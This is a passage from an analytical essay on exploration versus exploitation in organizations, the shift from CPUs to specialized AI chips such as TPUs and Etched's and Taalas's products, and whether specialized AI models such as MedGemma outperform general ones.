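The switch is worthwhile only if the organization will use the new method for more than six periods. But a manager who compares results in any of the first three periods will find that the old method yields more. A three-period trial is the worst choice, because it loses 9 and seems to confirm that the new method is inferior.

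The old method may also improve with practice. If it already yields 6, switching takes nine periods to break even, and if it yields 7, switching takes 18. An organization that keeps postponing the switch may therefore eventually be right to keep the old method, even though switching earlier would have been better.

Levitt and March expect organizations to escape the trap when the new method is much better. If it eventually yielded 14 instead of 8, the switch would break even after four periods. Faster learning also helps. If people mastered the new method in one period, the switch would break even after two periods. But an organization that chooses quickly between methods is more likely to fall into the trap, because it may drop the new one before learning to use it.

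### Core rigidities at Polaroid

An organization that wants to change may need to replace more than one method. Leonard-Barton (1992), in *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, argues that a company's special strengths combine technical systems, skills, ways of managing and values. These strengths become core rigidities when they get in the way of developing something new. The company may then have the right engineers but still judge their work by standards that suit its old products. (Some neural networks also become worse at learning new tasks after long training on earlier ones.)

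Polaroid is a well-documented example. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied how the company responded to digital imaging. Polaroid led instant photography, and its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s (Davies, *Technology & Strategy*). It sold cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film.

Polaroid's managers saw early that electronics might change photography. According to The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall*, the company set up an electronic imaging unit in 1981. Gavetti describes what followed in *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, an article for the Tuck School of Business. In the mid-1980s a team tried to build a digital camera that would print its own pictures, but the technology wasn't ready. The team switched to building an ordinary digital camera and by 1993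 had a working megapixel prototype for consumers, arguably the first of its kind.

Polaroid's senior managers still believed that the money in photography came from film and other supplies. They overruled the digital team, which had to work on a digital X-ray machine that flopped. Polaroid released its first consumer digital camera in 1996, when more than 40 competitors were already selling them. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

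Polaroid had explored the new technology and become good at it. In terms of March's simulation, some members had more accurate beliefs than the code contained, but the organization didn't update the code. Gavetti blames the senior managers' beliefs for this, which decades of success had reinforced.

Selling the 1993 camera might not have saved Polaroid. With so many competitors, the company might have earned little from cameras even if it had started earlier. Its managers could have been right that selling cameras was a poor business and still wrong to think that film would remain a good one.

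### What stories of failure leave out

Polaroid is a well-known case because it failed, so it is a poor guide to how often successful companies get stuck. Suppose 100 companies each ignore a different new technology, and 80 of those technologies fail. The 80 companies that ignored them saved money, but few people will write about them. Someone who reads only about the other 20 will conclude that ignoring new technology is always a mistake.

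Studying only the most successful companies is no better. In a second model, March showed that when many organizations compete, those with the most variable results are more likely to finish first, and also more likely to finish last. Suppose company results follow bell curves, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for cautious companies, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for bold ones. About 6.7% of bold companies will score above 3, compared with 0.6% of cautious ones, but 6.7% of bold companies will also score below −3, compared with 0.02% of cautious ones. Researchers who studied only the winners would therefore recommend boldness, without seeing that bold companies are also more likely to end up among the losers and do worse on average.

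March thought that computers might often make a company less likely to finish either first or last. More data and more detailed analysis would probably increase the reliability of its decisions faster than they improved its average results.

Writers also return to the same few failures. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that Kodak's failure to move from film to digital photography has become a standard example for managers and academics, who tend to blame inertia. Repeating the example doesn't add evidence from other companies.

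A detailed history can still show how a company got stuck, as Tripsas and Gavetti's does. To find out whether more exploration would usually help, researchers need samples that also include companies that did well.

### Does balancing the two improve performance?

Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, followed 279 manufacturers from the 1989 Standard & Poor's 500 index until 2004. They chose the companies for their size in 1989, so later failure did not affect which companies they included.

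The study measured exploration by counting words in 258,513 Reuters news items. Words such as "search", "risk" and "experiment" counted as exploration, and "production", "efficiency" and "implement" as exploitation. The study then compared the share of exploration words with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value.

Companies did best with a mixture, and about 80% of them explored less than the estimated optimum. The benefit was large in industries where companies spent heavily on research and development, small where spending was average, and close to zero where it was low.

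The evidence that a company can explore too much is weak. In an industry with average research spending, the estimates imply that Q is highest when about 73% of the counted words are exploratory. Q is then 0.12 higher than if none of the words were exploratory, but only 0.02 higher than if all of them were. The downward bend in the curve is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The study therefore provides stronger support for more exploration at the typical research-intensive company than for any particular balance.

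Word counts are also a rough measure. In a check on 14 companies, they correlated at 0.52 with people's classification of what the companies were doing. Market value partly reflects investors' hopes, so news about innovation might raise it even if the innovation never makes a profit.

Many other studies examine ambidexterity, the ability to both explore and exploit. *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (2013), a meta-analysis by Paulina Junni and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies. It found an average correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance, which would account for less than half of 1% of the differences in performance. The correlation was stronger in studies that relied on people's perceptions of performance, so some of it may come from managers who rate their companies highly in every respect.

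Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, estimated a correlation of 0.23 between combining exploration with exploitation and performance (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.33), which accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance. Results varied enormously between studies. Exploration alone had a correlation of 0.28 with performance and exploitation alone 0.26, so there is little sign that combining them adds anything. The two activities also tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.37. A company with more money or better managers can do more of both, so this doesn't refute March's trade-off between them. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether exploration improves performance or successful companies can afford more of it.

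Mathias (2014), in *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance*, combined 117 studies of more than 21,000 companies and found weaker effects for ambidexterity than for a focus on exploration or exploitation alone. According to *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, which covers 52 studies, the link between ambidexterity and performance is also weaker when studies measure long-term performance. This fits poorly with the theory, because March expected the benefits of exploration to appear in the long run.

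The largest of these analyses, by Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues (2025), covers 330 studies. Its results cast doubt on the assumption that exploration, exploitation or ambidexterity directly affects performance. Exploration and exploitation seem to improve performance by producing innovation, but the analysis did not find this for ambidexterity. Overall, the evidence that organizations benefit from doing each activity well is much stronger than the evidence that balancing them brings any special benefit.

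### When new knowledge soon goes out of date

It may seem obvious that companies should explore more when their environment changes quickly. Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, found that this is often wrong. In their simulation, an organization repeatedly chooses among ten options, each with its own unknown chance of success. It learns about an option only by trying it. The probability of choosing option *i* is

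*m*ᵢ = exp(10*q*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(10*q*ⱼ/τ)

where *q*ᵢ is the organization's current estimate of the option's chance of success, the sum runs over all the options, and τ sets how much the organization explores. Suppose there are only three options, with estimates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. If τ is close to zero, the organization always chooses the second. If τ is 0.5 it chooses the second 79% of the time, and if τ is 1 it does so 58% of the time.

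In a stable world, a moderate amount of exploration (τ of about 0.56) was best. Posen and Levinthal then added random shocks, each of which gave about half the options a new probability of success. When shocks were very rare, the organization did best by exploring a little more than in a stable world. But over most of the range they tested, the best amount of exploration fell as shocks became more frequent.

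Change makes existing knowledge less useful, but it also shortens the useful life of what the organization learns next. In the competency trap example, suppose an upheaval in any period could make both methods worthless. If nothing else limits how long the organization can use them, switching to the new method is worthwhile only when the chance of an upheaval is below about 21% per period. Above that, the new method is too likely to become obsolete before it has made up for what the organization gave up to learn it.

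LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, objected that Posen and Levinthal's simulated organization never forgets. It judges an option by the average of all its past results, so after a long run of successes it needs many failures to notice that the option has become worse. LiCalzi and Marchiori made the organization likely to discard older results when they differed from recent ones, and ran the simulation for 5,000 periods as well as the original 500. In worlds with shocks, the best amount of exploration fell steadily as shocks became more frequent. In a stable world, forgetting lowered the best amount of exploration (τ) over 500 periods from 0.56 to 0.40.

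The direction of change matters as well as its speed. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (2015) reports that exploration's value is undermined when the environment frequently changes direction. What a company learns about making smaller and lighter cameras will stay useful for years if customers keep wanting them, but not if tastes keep reversing. This may be why Uotila and colleagues found the largest benefits from exploration in research-intensive industries, where technology changes quickly but often builds on earlier advances.

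## Why is computing moving from general-purpose chips to AI accelerators?

Chip designers also have to guess how their customers' needs will change. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and that it makes economic sense only if its intended use lasts more than three years. For decades the safe choice was the central processing unit (CPU), which can run any program. AI companies now do most of their computing on AI accelerators, which are good at a narrower range of work because they are designed for the arithmetic of neural networks.

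### What flexibility costs a chip

A CPU's designers don't know which programs it will run, so they give much of the chip to circuits that supply the arithmetic units with data and instructions instead of doing arithmetic themselves. Some of these circuits store recently used data nearby, and others predict which instruction will come next.

A neural network needs little of this help. Each layer multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs takes 65,536 multiplications, and the programmer knows in advance which multiplications they are.

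*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which uses this regularity. The chip's main component is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which can only multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. At 700 million steps a second, the grid can do 92 trillion operations a second.

The designers also built the cells to work on 8-bit integers, which are usually precise enough for running a trained network. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them can take a thirteenth of the energy. The TPU can also handle 16-bit integers, but at a quarter of the speed.

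Fixing the data flow saves more energy, because reading from a large memory uses much more power than arithmetic does. In the TPU, the weights stay in their cells while the inputs move from cell to cell across the grid, so the chip can read an input once and use it 256 times. Since so little is left to decide while a program runs, the control circuits take up 2% of the chip.

A larger grid would have made the chip slower on some networks. One of Google's networks used a 600-by-600 table of weights, which the chip had to process in pieces. The chip's 256-by-256 grid handled it in nine pieces, which took 18 microseconds. A 512-by-512 grid would have needed only four pieces, but each would have taken four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

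### The first TPU against its rivals

Google had discussed specialized chips since 2006, but its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few programs suited to them almost for free. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres. They designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months.

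Jouppi and colleagues compared Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) used in the same data centres. GPUs were originally made for video games and do many simple calculations at once. The test used six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's demand for inference, which means running a trained network.

The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, when each network is weighted by how much Google used it. But the speedup varied a lot between networks. One ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the CPU, while another ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

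The TPU also did roughly 30 to 80 times as much work per watt, not counting the ordinary server that each group of TPUs needs. With the server included, it did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

These ratios describe chips from 2015. Nvidia has since added matrix-multiplication circuits to its GPUs, so the gap today is probably much smaller.

The TPU's designers specialized it for matrix multiplication, which has remained central to neural networks as their designs have changed. Most of the networks Google used in 2016 were types that have since lost ground to the transformer, a 2017 design that underlies most current language models. But transformers also consist mainly of matrix multiplication, and Google still makes TPUs.

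### Why the CPU won for so long

Specialized chips are much better than CPUs at some tasks, but they stayed rare until the 2010s, partly because CPUs kept improving so quickly. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that CPUs improved through a cycle in which sales paid for better chips, and better chips attracted more buyers, who paid for the next round. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster after 1971.

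Anyone who designed a specialized chip risked losing its speed advantage to this progress. When CPUs improved by 48% a year, they would catch up with a chip twice as fast in under two years. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, catching up would take nine years.

Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialized chips a designer would have to make before the investment paid off. They assume both specialized and general-purpose chips can use the latest manufacturing methods. The specialized design is at a disadvantage because its fixed costs are spread over fewer chips, so its owner can't replace it as often.

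| Speed advantage of the specialized chip | Break-even when CPUs improve 48% a year | Break-even when CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The slowdown matters most for specialized chips that have a small advantage over CPUs. These chips used to be worth building only for the largest markets. Because CPUs now improve more slowly, customers also keep their old computers longer, and some move to specialized chips. This leaves less money for improving CPUs just as improvement becomes more expensive. A factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the number of companies with a leading-edge factory had fallen from 25 to four in little more than a decade.

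Some users can't switch to specialized chips. These chips help when a program does many calculations in parallel, in a regular order, accesses memory rarely, and doesn't need much precision. Databases don't fit this description well. Scientists with unusual calculations may need too few chips to justify designing one, and thousands of small users may fail to organize a joint order. Thompson and Spanuth expect all these users to remain on CPUs that improve ever more slowly, although cloud companies can help by buying specialized chips and renting them out.

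Their account explains the timing of the shift well. It is less clear that computing as a whole will fragment, because GPUs may now have their own cycle, in which AI companies' purchases pay for each new generation.

### How many chips justify a design?

Suppose a company can design its own accelerator for $300 million and save $3,000 on each chip it would otherwise have bought. It breaks even at 100,000 chips.

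Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a new kind of AI model makes the design obsolete halfway through the production run. The company then expects to make only 85% of the chips it planned, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. It has to plan for 100,000/0.85, or about 118,000 chips, to break even on average.

Competing chips will probably improve in the meantime. If the saving also falls to $1,500 per chip in the second half of the run, the company has to plan for about 148,000 chips. All these figures assume the company can stop production when the design becomes obsolete. If it had made every chip in advance, it would also lose what it spent on the unused ones.

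The largest AI companies buy enough chips to pass such thresholds even with a modest saving. Etched, a chip company, argued in 2024 that if running a model costs $10 billion, a 1% improvement is worth $100 million, which would pay for a custom chip project.

### From flexible to fixed

Companies now sell or plan chips at many points between a CPU and a chip that can do only one thing.

| Kind of chip | What the designer fixes | Example | What could make it useless |
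|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Very little | Intel's server chips | Little except better chips |
| GPU | Many similar calculations at once | Nvidia's B300 | Work that can't be done in parallel |
| Custom accelerator | Mainly matrix multiplication | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium | AI that relies on other operations |
| Single-architecture chip | One family of models | Etched's Sohu, as announced in 2024 | A replacement for that family |
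| Single-model chip | One model's weights | Taalas's HC1 | A better model |

Etched designed its Sohu chip to run only transformers. It said that one server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 Nvidia H100 GPUs, but admitted that the chips would be "useless" if another architecture replaced transformers.

To show how much computing power GPUs give up for flexibility, Etched calculated that only 3.3% of an H100's transistors multiply matrices. That figure exaggerates the possible gain from specializing, because any accelerator also needs memory and connections. Even in Google's first TPU, the grid that multiplies matrices filled only a quarter of the chip.

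By July 2026 Etched had moved back towards flexibility. Its hardware is now "architecture-agnostic" and runs Mamba, a non-transformer model, according to a press release in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation* (2026). The release also says that customers no longer have to bet on one model design. Etched now looks for its advantage in features that don't depend on which architecture wins. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes two of them, arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage and a faster way for chips to share memory.

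Customers and investors have responded well. Etched reported over $1 billion in contracts in June 2026, and Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that the trading firm Jane Street, its first customer, installed a rack in July. This suggests that Etched could make a competitive product without the risk of building a transformer-only chip. A transformer-only chip might also have succeeded, since transformers still dominate.

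Taalas, a Canadian company, specialized further than Etched had planned to. Its HC1 chip builds the weights of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into its circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user. On the same model, The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for chips from Cerebras and 600 for those from Groq, two other makers of fast inference hardware. The HC1 also costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). These speeds are per user and don't measure total output, since a GPU can serve many users at once.

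Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, points out that the built-in model dated from July 2024, so it was already 19 months old when the chip appeared, and that Taalas had compressed it heavily. Users can adjust how much text the model considers and add small sets of extra weights, but they can't replace the model.

Taalas has tried to reduce the work of making a chip for a new model. A new model requires changes to only two of the chip's more than 100 layers and takes about two months, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). In the example of the workshop choosing between two machines, the specialized machine was the better choice even when the task was uncertain, because rebuilding it cost little. If Taalas can keep to two months, the same reasoning favours its approach for a company that expects to use one model for a year or more.

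In August 2026 the GPU maker AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license technology from Groq. Both companies seem to want specialized equipment for the steady load and flexible equipment for the rest, as the electric utilities had with water and steam power.

### The hardware lottery

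Chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. By 1989 researchers had most of the methods they needed, but CPUs were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. The networks became practical only when researchers tried GPUs, which were designed for other purposes. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

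Hooker worries that accelerators will make the next unusual idea even harder to test. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to make image recognition less sensitive to camera angle. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative to the usual way of generating text.

It is hard to tell how much this holds back progress because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily check whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks show that unusual research becomes harder, but they may also have been a poor idea. Research can also influence which hardware gets made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them.

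In 2024 Etched presented the hardware lottery as a commercial advantage. It argued that once chips like Sohu were on the market, a rival to the transformer would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. Two years later Etched advertised that its hardware could run such rivals.

The market as a whole is less locked in than Hooker's argument might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips, which remain programmable, still provide most of the world's AI computing power. Leading AI developers also continue to order GPUs in very large quantities. Anthropic, for example, has an agreement with AMD to deploy up to two gigawatts of them.

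Programmability is one plausible reason customers stay with GPUs, because they can adopt a new kind of model by changing software. But GPUs also have a large body of software that competitors have struggled to match, and customers might stay for that even if they never changed models. The two advantages are hard to separate, since programmers wrote that software because GPUs were programmable.

Google is the main exception. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. This fits Thompson and Spanuth's prediction that companies with enough demand to cover the fixed costs would be among the first to specialize.

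### How fast do AI chips lose value?

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that AI hardware would last five or six years, and that two or three was more realistic. Early that year, Amazon had shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half.

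The choice of depreciation period has a large effect on reported profit. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $8,000 a year after running costs. If the owner depreciates it over six years, depreciation is $5,000 a year and the reported profit is $3,000. Over three years, depreciation is $10,000 a year and the owner reports a $2,000 loss. The owner receives the same cash either way, but if the chip stops earning after three years, it will have brought in $24,000, which is less than it cost.

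An old chip can stay busy while earning much less than it used to, so the continued use of old chips, which defenders of the longer lives point to, is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run. If newer chips push the price of that work down from $2 to 60 cents, the old chip's hourly earnings after running costs fall 82%, from $1.70 to 30 cents. Its owner should still keep it running, because the purchase price is a sunk cost. If electricity is scarce, though, the owner may have to retire it sooner to free power for a newer chip.

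Sales figures don't settle the dispute either. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100, first sold in 2022, brought in less than 10%. These figures show which chips buyers prefer when they buy new ones, but they don't measure how much an installed H100 can earn.

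Long contracts also keep old chips in use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under such contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years. If the rent is fixed, the customer rather than the owner bears the loss when prices fall.

The price of a new contract for an old chip is better evidence. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in late 2025 that when a contract for some of its H100s ended, it rented them again at 95% of the original price. That counts against the chips lasting only two or three years. But CoreWeave benefits if investors believe its chips last. Computing power was also scarce at the time, so the price might fall once supply catches up with demand.

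A chip with a built-in model also loses value as soon as customers prefer a different model, even if no faster chip exists. Taalas can put a newer model into its next chips, but customers can't change the model in the chips they already own. By contrast, when the best models outgrow a GPU, its owner can still use it for smaller models or other work.

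## Do specialized AI systems do better than general ones?

A company with programmable chips still has to decide how broad its AI models should be. The strongest AI systems today are general models, which can write programs, answer medical questions and plan a holiday. But specialized systems still do better at some tasks, and they often cost much less.

People call four kinds of AI system "specialized." The first is a model trained for one field only, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The second is a general model that is fine-tuned, or trained further, on data from one field. Google made MedGemma this way, by training its general model Gemma 3 on medical data. The third is a general model with instructions and tools for one kind of work but no extra training, such as some coding assistants. The fourth is a team of agents (models that work in steps and use tools)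 with different roles, where, for example, one plans, another writes and a third checks.

These kinds of specialization differ in how easy they are to undo. Turning AlphaFold into a legal adviser would mean starting again, but a company can turn a coding assistant into a travel agent by changing its instructions and tools.

### Medical models against general ones

Many direct comparisons come from medicine, where general models did well early on. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, with elaborate prompts. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that general models often beat models with extensive medical training.

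The general models were often larger or newer, so that doesn't show that medical training is useless. A fairer test compares a model with its own fine-tuned version. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for MedGemma. The table shows scores out of 100 for the smallest version, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model.

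| Task | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 52.4 | 64.1 | 93.9 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Tissue slides | 37.1 | 69.8 | 42.7 |
| Retina images | 14.4 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 32.0 | 50.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning helped on every task, but it made up for the difference in size only on some kinds of image. The slide and retina tests favour MedGemma somewhat, because it had trained on other images from the same collections. The X-rays came from a collection it had not trained on, so its lead there is better evidence. MedGemma also cost far less to run, and the most expensive model in the study had 500 times the computing cost of the small version. Google has released stronger general models since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so MedGemma's lead on images may have shrunk.

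Google, which developed MedGemma, ran these tests itself, and outside results are more mixed. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter version beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions. In *PsychiatryBench* (2026), MedGemma classified disorders well but scored 81.7% on treatment planning, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) found that MedGemma did no better than plain Gemma 3 on photographs of wounds, while ChatGPT scored highest at 72.5%.

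Most other medical models do worse than MedGemma. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on text from real clinical practice, found that they usually score lower than general models, partly because their developers started from models that are now outdated.

### Two studies of the same product

Doctors usually choose between finished products rather than bare models. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, is popular with American doctors. Two studies in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about it.

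*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a dispute over a study comparing general and specialized AI in medicine. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed two specialized tools, OpenEvidence and a similar one from UpToDate. AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 doctors graded the answers to 100 real questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training and that the researchers had wanted to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures.

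Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 did worst. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the survey.

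In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of product that did better. Oermann's team took theirs from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask the two products different questions. When Feng and colleagues used questions from an independent benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14 points, so the source of the questions probably explains some of its advantage but not all.

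Neither study can show whether medical training made the difference, because OpenEvidence also has its own way of finding sources and presenting answers. A general model with the same tools might do as well. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), another clinical product, Doctorina, made the best diagnoses in 150 simulated consultations, but Claude Opus 5 was slightly better at managing the patient's care.

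### Why are the strongest models general?

Three explanations are that skills carry over between fields, that training costs can be spread across many fields, and that few fields are large enough to cover the cost of a top model of their own. These explanations depend on one another, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model for 50 fields, or $20 million per field. If the fields had nothing in common, each would benefit only from its own $20 million. A specialist model trained for $20 million could then match the general model in its field, so sharing the cost would gain nothing.

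Now suppose half the training teaches skills that every field needs, such as reading, reasoning and following instructions. Each field benefits from $500 million of common training and $10 million of its own. A specialist built from scratch would need $510 million of training to match the general model in its field, and its developer could recover that cost only in a very large market. A company that already has the general model can instead spend another $10 million on medical training, which is why fine-tuning is usually more attractive than starting again.

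Breadth alone doesn't make a model strong. The small version of Gemma 3 is also a general model, but it scores about 40 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on exam questions. The best test would compare a leading general model with a medical model trained on the same budget, but few companies would pay to train one. The medical comparisons therefore can't show how much of the general models' lead comes from shared skills and how much from larger budgets.

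AlphaFold is a case where a specialist makes sense, probably because reading the internet teaches a model little about how proteins fold.

Rapid progress also shortens the advantage of fine-tuned models, as it once did for specialized chips. If fine-tuning adds 10 points to a model's score and each new general model scores 4 points higher than the last, the third new release will overtake the fine-tuned model. Its developer then has to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer model.

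### Small models for routine work

An agent may call a language model hundreds of times to finish one job, and many of these calls are simple, such as filling in a form. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that developers waste money by sending every call to one large general model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for hard cases.

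Suppose a large model costs 20 cents a call and a small one costs 1 cent. If the small model tries every call and passes the 20% it can't handle to the large one, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 5 cents. This saves 15 cents a call compared with using the large model alone, but only if the small model correctly identifies the calls it can't handle. If an unnoticed mistake costs $3 to fix, the saving disappears once the share of calls with such mistakes is 5 percentage points higher than with the large model alone.

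A very small model can be enough for a narrow job. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (2026) reports that a model with 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests better than two models with 7 billion, one general and one medical. The comparison was uneven, because only the small model was trained on the hospital's own data. The result shows that training a model on a hospital's categories can matter more than training it on medicine. A larger model trained on the same data might have done even better.

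Some doctors divide their questions in a similar way. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Fine-tuning can damage a model's earlier skills because it changes the weights those skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026) suggests forgetting as one reason most medical models did no better than several general ones, though differences in the models' age and size could also explain the result.

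Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old training material with the new. When Google adapted the part of MedGemma that processes images, 2% of the training mixture was medical. The medical share was about 12% in the next stage, which trained the language model to use those images. MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on general tests.

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers tested the networks only on the current one, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple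 linear model, or worse.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the floor never changed. Most of the units in its network had become inactive. The researchers preserved plasticity by continually resetting a very small share of the least-used units to random values. Keeping the weights small also helped in many cases.

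These networks were small by current standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters by training them on several languages and then measuring how well they learned Vietnamese. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but doubling a model's size less than doubled how long it did so. The largest had less than a tenth as many parameters as the small MedGemma, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for the leading models.

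The language models also lost plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training. Long training can therefore reduce plasticity even without a switch between tasks, including in general models.

Developers can avoid much of the harm of specializing a model by keeping a copy of the original. If a medical version turns out badly, they can delete it and start again from the copy. They lose the money they spent on fine-tuning, but they still have the general model. A yeast that has lost the genes for digesting a sugar has no such copy. Saved copies help less when a system has to keep learning while it works, as a robot might.

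### When should a team of agents divide the work?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, all with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time and single agents 35%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57% of the time, the best kind of team 35%, and the worst 17%.

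The financial task had parts that agents could research at the same time, while in Minecraft each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. The agents used much of their budget on messages to one another.

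Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. Teams may therefore help less often as models improve, at least on tasks of the same difficulty.

Adding agents eventually makes coordination harder, as adding people does in Becker and Murphy's model of teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each processed the least text in teams of about eight. The team's total kept rising beyond that size, so a team of eight isn't necessarily the cheapest to run.

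If a team is worthwhile, its members can specialize or each do the whole job. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied this choice in a game where two agents make soup. They predicted that agents would specialize when they could not easily work side by side. Their measure is the speed-up from adding a second cook who does every step:

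*S* = 1 / Σ(*f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ)

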